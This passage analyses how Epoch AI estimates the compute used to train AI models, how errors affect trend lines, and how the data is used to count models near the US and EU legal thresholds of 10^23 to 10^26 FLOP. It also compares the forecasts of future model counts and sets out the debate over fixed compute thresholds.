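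Post-training compute then grew quickly. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a report on Epoch's analysis in 2025, put typical reasoning training at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that started at 10^24 FLOP would use as much compute as the whole Grok 4 run in about a year. Josh You of Epoch expected growth to slow to around fourfold a year after that.

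Epoch defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, including the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. A separate column for fine-tuning compute has entries for 260 models. In practice, what a figure includes probably depends on how Epoch obtained it. Epoch's field for training time covers every phase, including reinforcement learning, so a hardware estimate based on it would include post-training, while an operation count based on the size of the pre-training dataset would not. *Catch up algorithmic progress* says the compute figures it took from Epoch generally cover only pre-training. Its author believes the missing part is below 10 percent for the vast majority of the models in the analysis, though not for Grok 4.

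Reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model generates its attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, before training on them at the usual 6. Developers seldom publish how many tokens the model generated. Generating text also uses the chips less efficiently. In a comparison of research spending and training costs, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. At the reinforcement learning rates, a million hours on an Nvidia H800 could represent 1.8 to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The pre-training range is well below the 30 to 50 percent in the documentation, so two hardware estimates from Epoch can differ noticeably for the same number of chip-hours.

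Adding the phases together is also problematic because a FLOP of reasoning training and a FLOP of pre-training don't produce the same improvement, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include some of the large model's compute.

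### Effects on trend lines

Random errors have little effect on Epoch's main trend, which is that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At that rate, compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years. If the trend were based on only two points six years apart, and the last point were three times too high, the true rate would still be 4.2-fold a year.

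Omissions that all bias the estimates in the same direction are more serious. Suppose post-training rose from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount over two years, and the records didn't include it. The latest totals would then be half what they should be, and if recorded compute grew fivefold a year, actual compute would have grown about sevenfold a year.

Secrecy could also hide growth in training compute altogether. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, from July 2025, although the trend predicted a much larger run by then. Developers may have focused on post-training smaller models instead. Epoch noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Or larger runs may have taken place, but developers didn't disclose enough for anyone to estimate their compute. The database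 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Errors matter most in studies that pick out extreme values. *Catch up algorithmic progress* estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given test score falls by fitting a line through the models that set a new low at each score. An estimate that is far too low sets a false record, while one that is far too high usually drops out of the analysis. Early versions found that the compute needed fell 200-fold a year, partly because of database entries for two models, Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, that the author later judged wrong. With corrections, and with only Confident and Likely records, the result was between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Including the Speculative records gave one score level a rate of more than 10^16-fold a year, based on three models released within about two months.

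Leaving out models that lack compute estimates distorts the same analysis. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of performance first, plausibly with less compute, but it had no usable compute estimate. Grok 3 therefore became the starting point for that level, which made the later fall in compute look steeper than it probably was.

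## Counting models near legal compute thresholds

Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and the European Union have used thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to decide which AI models their rules cover. Journalists and policy researchers use Epoch's data to estimate how many models exceed each threshold.

### The thresholds in law

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. In October 2024, Epoch AI believed that no model in its data had passed the threshold, and expected the first to do so in 2024 or 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations,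 and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold if the provider shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

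The Act doesn't state how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, set a non-binding test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The April draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

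The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. Its eight unnamed examples ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One with 600 million parameters is above the threshold while one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model's developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. The draft had included research models from non-commercial groups that were below 10^23, but the Commission decided these models were unrepresentative. Epoch had used 10^23 as its threshold since April 2024, but the Commission justified the number with its eight examples rather than with Epoch's work.

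The guidelines also specify what a developer must count toward 10^25. The total includes fine-tuning and generating any training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count, and neither does training a larger model that the new one learned from. The guidelines allow the developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. Epoch's figures often leave out some post-training, so a model slightly below 10^25 in the database could be above it by the legal count.

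### Epoch's count at 10^25 FLOP

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its staff reviewed the recent releases of seven developers in full: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Anthropic was not among them, although five of its models are on the list.

The staff used test scores to find models from lesser-known developers. On common benchmarks and two leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and Stanford's HELM, they looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models they took to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On two Chinese leaderboards, they used a lower cutoff and examined every model that outscored models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

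Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared the quality of their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose training took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better in user preference tests, and both companies had enough chips for a larger training run, so Epoch included both models.

Epoch doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B count as one model. At the time, discussions about the AI Act suggested that regulators would ignore a fine-tune unless it significantly changed the model's risks. The Commission's later guidelines took a similar approach, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

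The list may still count some training runs more than once. It has separate entries for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, all three entries share one pre-training run.

Epoch also named 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not rule out. Including all of them would bring the total to 55.

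The list stops in mid-2025, and Epoch's data page from July 2026 has no newer count at 10^25 or 10^26. Anyone can download the database and filter it by training compute, but this would probably undercount the models, because the list gives no compute figure for eight of its 33 models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included those eight because of their performance and their developers' resources.

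### How uncertain the count is

Epoch rated 9 of its 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Even high-precision entries are not always based on a figure from the developer. Epoch estimated the compute for Grok 3, one of the high-precision entries, from its training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch also rated Llama 4 Behemoth high-precision, although Meta was still training it.

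Six entries are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so close to the threshold that an overestimate of 30 percent would put the true value below it. Inflection-2.5 is the most debatable of them. Its developer, Inflection AI, said that training took 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, which gives:

0.40 × 2.1 × 10^25 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The 8.4 × 10^24 figure for Inflection-2.5 is below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch nevertheless lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2, whose developer reported using that amount. The argument is weak, since a newer model can do better with less compute. Inflection-2.5 came out about four months after Inflection-2. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching Inflection-2 after four months would take only 7.1 × 10^24. The 8.4 ×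 10^24 figure is therefore quite plausible. Even at Epoch's figure, neither model would clearly be covered by the AI Act, because the Act applies only above 10^25, whereas Epoch also counts models at exactly that level.

Benchmark imputation may also inflate the count. In Epoch's test of the method, two models had true values a little under the threshold, and the method put both above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Both would have been on the list if their developers had not disclosed their training details. Two models is a tiny sample, but it makes an imputed value of 1.6 × 10^25, such as the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro, poor evidence that a model is above the threshold.

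Only two models on the list, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), are above 10^26. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below 10^26. Adding Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, brings the total to two or three, depending on whether Claude Opus 4 is counted.

### Forecasts

Two groups used Epoch's notable models in spring 2025 to forecast how fast these counts would grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run each year:

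compute of largest run = spending on chips × speed per dollar × duration

The forecast spreads smaller models out below the largest training run in the same proportions as in 2010 to 2024, and assumes the number of notable models grows 18 percent a year. In the median scenario, spending on chips for the largest run roughly triples each year and reaches $200 billion by 2030, which leads to 235 models above 10^26 FLOP. The total falls to 61 if spending stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest, and rises to 528 if spending reaches $1 trillion and 56 models come near. The high scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while Epoch expected all the world's AI data centers to have around 100. Epoch called this scenario unlikely.

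Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, began instead with all the compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40 percent would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, the models in each tenfold size band together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, used 90 percent of the total. They filled each band with randomly sampled models until its compute ran out.

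| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 |

The numbers are medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The forecasts for 2026 are close, but Epoch's median for the end of 2027 is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

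Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their intervals. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested.

Their forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP was on course in mid-2025. Epoch had counted 24 such models at the end of 2024 and 33 about six months later. At that pace, the count would have reached 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast's median of 45.

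The 10^26 forecasts are harder to judge. To match Epoch's median, the count would have had to rise from the two or three models known in July 2025 to ten by the end of the year. At the median scenario's growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, starting from Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times the compute of Grok 4, which was still the largest run known to Epoch AI at that point. This makes the upper half of Epoch's range look much less likely for the next few years, but it doesn't prove that the model counts are too high, since many developers could have trained models between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

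Both forecasts will also undercount models once a threshold is far below the compute used in the largest training runs. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate. A projection from these 84 would have missed about three-quarters of the 324.

The same will happen at 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size was exceptional in 2023, so the resulting model was likely to be notable. But once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, a 10^25 run will cost less than 1 percent as much, assuming the same price per FLOP. It will then miss Epoch's cost criterion, and the model will have to qualify through its performance, users or citations. Kumar and Manning therefore regard their medians as closer to a lower bound. Their estimate of 165 models by 2028 could easily be too low even if their forecast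 of total compute is right.

### How journalists and officials use the counts

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack used Epoch's data to show how many models they could cover. It reported at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

Those 327 models don't exactly match the set that the guidelines cover. Epoch's large-scale list includes DeepMind's two Go programs, which can't generate language or images, and the guidelines exclude models with such narrow abilities even if they used ten times the threshold. The list may also include models that were never offered in the EU. Conversely, a model below 10^23 can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The figure is therefore a rough indication of scale. It still suggests that raising the threshold from 10^22 mattered, since hundreds of models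 in Epoch's data had already passed that lower level by 2024.

Officials have also taken an interest in the forecasts. Epoch thanked a staff member at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout its project. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that draws on Epoch's data. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla is one of its four authors. The study is outside advice and not the Commission's position.

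### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Rahman and colleagues noted in April 2024 that thresholds may need to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues later recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with a review twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Epoch's counts suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would have suited that aim only briefly. In mid-2025 it would have covered two models, one of them doubtful. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it would cover 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. The regular reviews therefore seem more important than the new threshold.

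A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though their intervals run from 6 to 35. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six models on Epoch's mid-2025 list would reach it. But every developer's duties would then depend on an estimate of one company's training run, whose size the company might not disclose. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the trend across several leading models instead.

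As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can match one that would have needed about 2 × 10^26 in 2023. A regulator worried about a specific ability, such as helping to design a weapon, would therefore want to lower the threshold over time, while one that wants to examine the newest and least understood models would want to raise it. The AI Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold.

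Other critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that cites Hooker's essay, argues that a model's abilities depend on more than training compute and that its risks depend on more than its abilities. Cohere develops language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them, but reasoning models, which also use compute while answering, have since strengthened the first claim.

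In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models deserve further scrutiny. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for this because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it, but capability tests can't be run until a model exists. The Commission's guidelines similarly describe compute as an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

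Hooker's criticism is strong against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger. It is weaker against the AI Act, which lets a provider contest its model's classification and lets the Commission designate a smaller model. Designation only helps if someone notices the smaller model, so the filter can still miss a dangerous one.

Regulators also need to know whether developers are reporting their compute accurately. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers estimate it both from their hardware and by counting operations, so that regulators can compare the results. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman argues that compute rules need supporting measures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.
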